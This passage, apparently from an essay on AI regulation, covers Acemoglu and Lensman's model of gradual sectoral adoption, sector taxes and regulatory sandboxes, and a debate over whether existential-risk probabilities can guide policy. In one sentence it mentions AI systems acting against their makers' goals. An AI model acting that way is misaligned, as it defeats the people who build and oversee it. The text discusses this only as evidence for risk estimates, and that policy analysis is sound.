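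It is therefore best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption in this example because the damage from a disaster is at least as large as the technology's output, so it rises as the technology improves. When possible damages are small, faster improvement favours quicker adoption.

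Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, so it would adopt AI early even though society would want it to wait. A regulator who can distinguish between sectors can correct this by taxing each one according to the harm its companies ignore.

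If the regulator can set only one tax for everyone, it can slow adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. A uniform tax produces the best result only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the companies in them. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until the technology looks safer. In their model, this is always better than no regulation, but the regulator must still know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

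This supports restricting dangerous uses before restricting a whole model, though it applies better to hospitals and employers than to criminals, who can use any model that a low-risk sector reaches through a public website. For misuse, the closest equivalent to delaying adoption in a sector is blocking a subject inside the model. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

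Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that years without a disaster are reassuring can also fail. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it exploded, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example's starting probability of 20% is a guess. Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey's median estimate of about 10% for existential risk and doubled it to include lesser disasters.

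### Should governments use these estimates at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider the ways a forecaster might justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past events similar to human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

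A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

Their other objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models has to justify the risk estimate to the people who would lose from the restriction, and opponents do not have to prove that the risk is low.

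Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He also thinks forecasters can estimate parts of the problem from experience, such as how often AI systems have acted against their makers' goals. He recommends maximin (choosing the option with the best worst case), but this rule suits most models badly because people care about the benefits they would lose if the models were restricted.

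Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a stronger reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by pointing out that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions when they call the risk neither urgent nor serious and say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Refusing to estimate H favours release, because a government that releases the model without an estimate has acted as if H were below the threshold.

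Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately put the burden of justification on whoever wants to limit freedom. This view is reasonable for banning a model, but less persuasive for a duty to test or disclose, which limits freedom much less. This view also gives no weight to people who never agreed to bear the risk of an epidemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the numbers is strongest for human extinction. Righetti's estimate for biological attacks is still very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 total deaths a year, but other people can check and replace its parts. A regulator can also publish the threshold instead of a value for H, such as harm worth 19 times the model's benefits, and explain why it thinks the danger is above or below that. People who disagree can then challenge the reasoning or B, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost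 to a restriction either.

Both sides want better evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that demanding too much proof before regulating can leave governments without the information they need, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands to delay action. They want early rules that produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would also fund research on how attackers use AI in practice.

In 2025 the group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much chatbots helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. Their estimates also converged after they saw each other's forecasts. A regulator unsure whether to withhold a model could order a similar trial and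 delay the release until it had the results.
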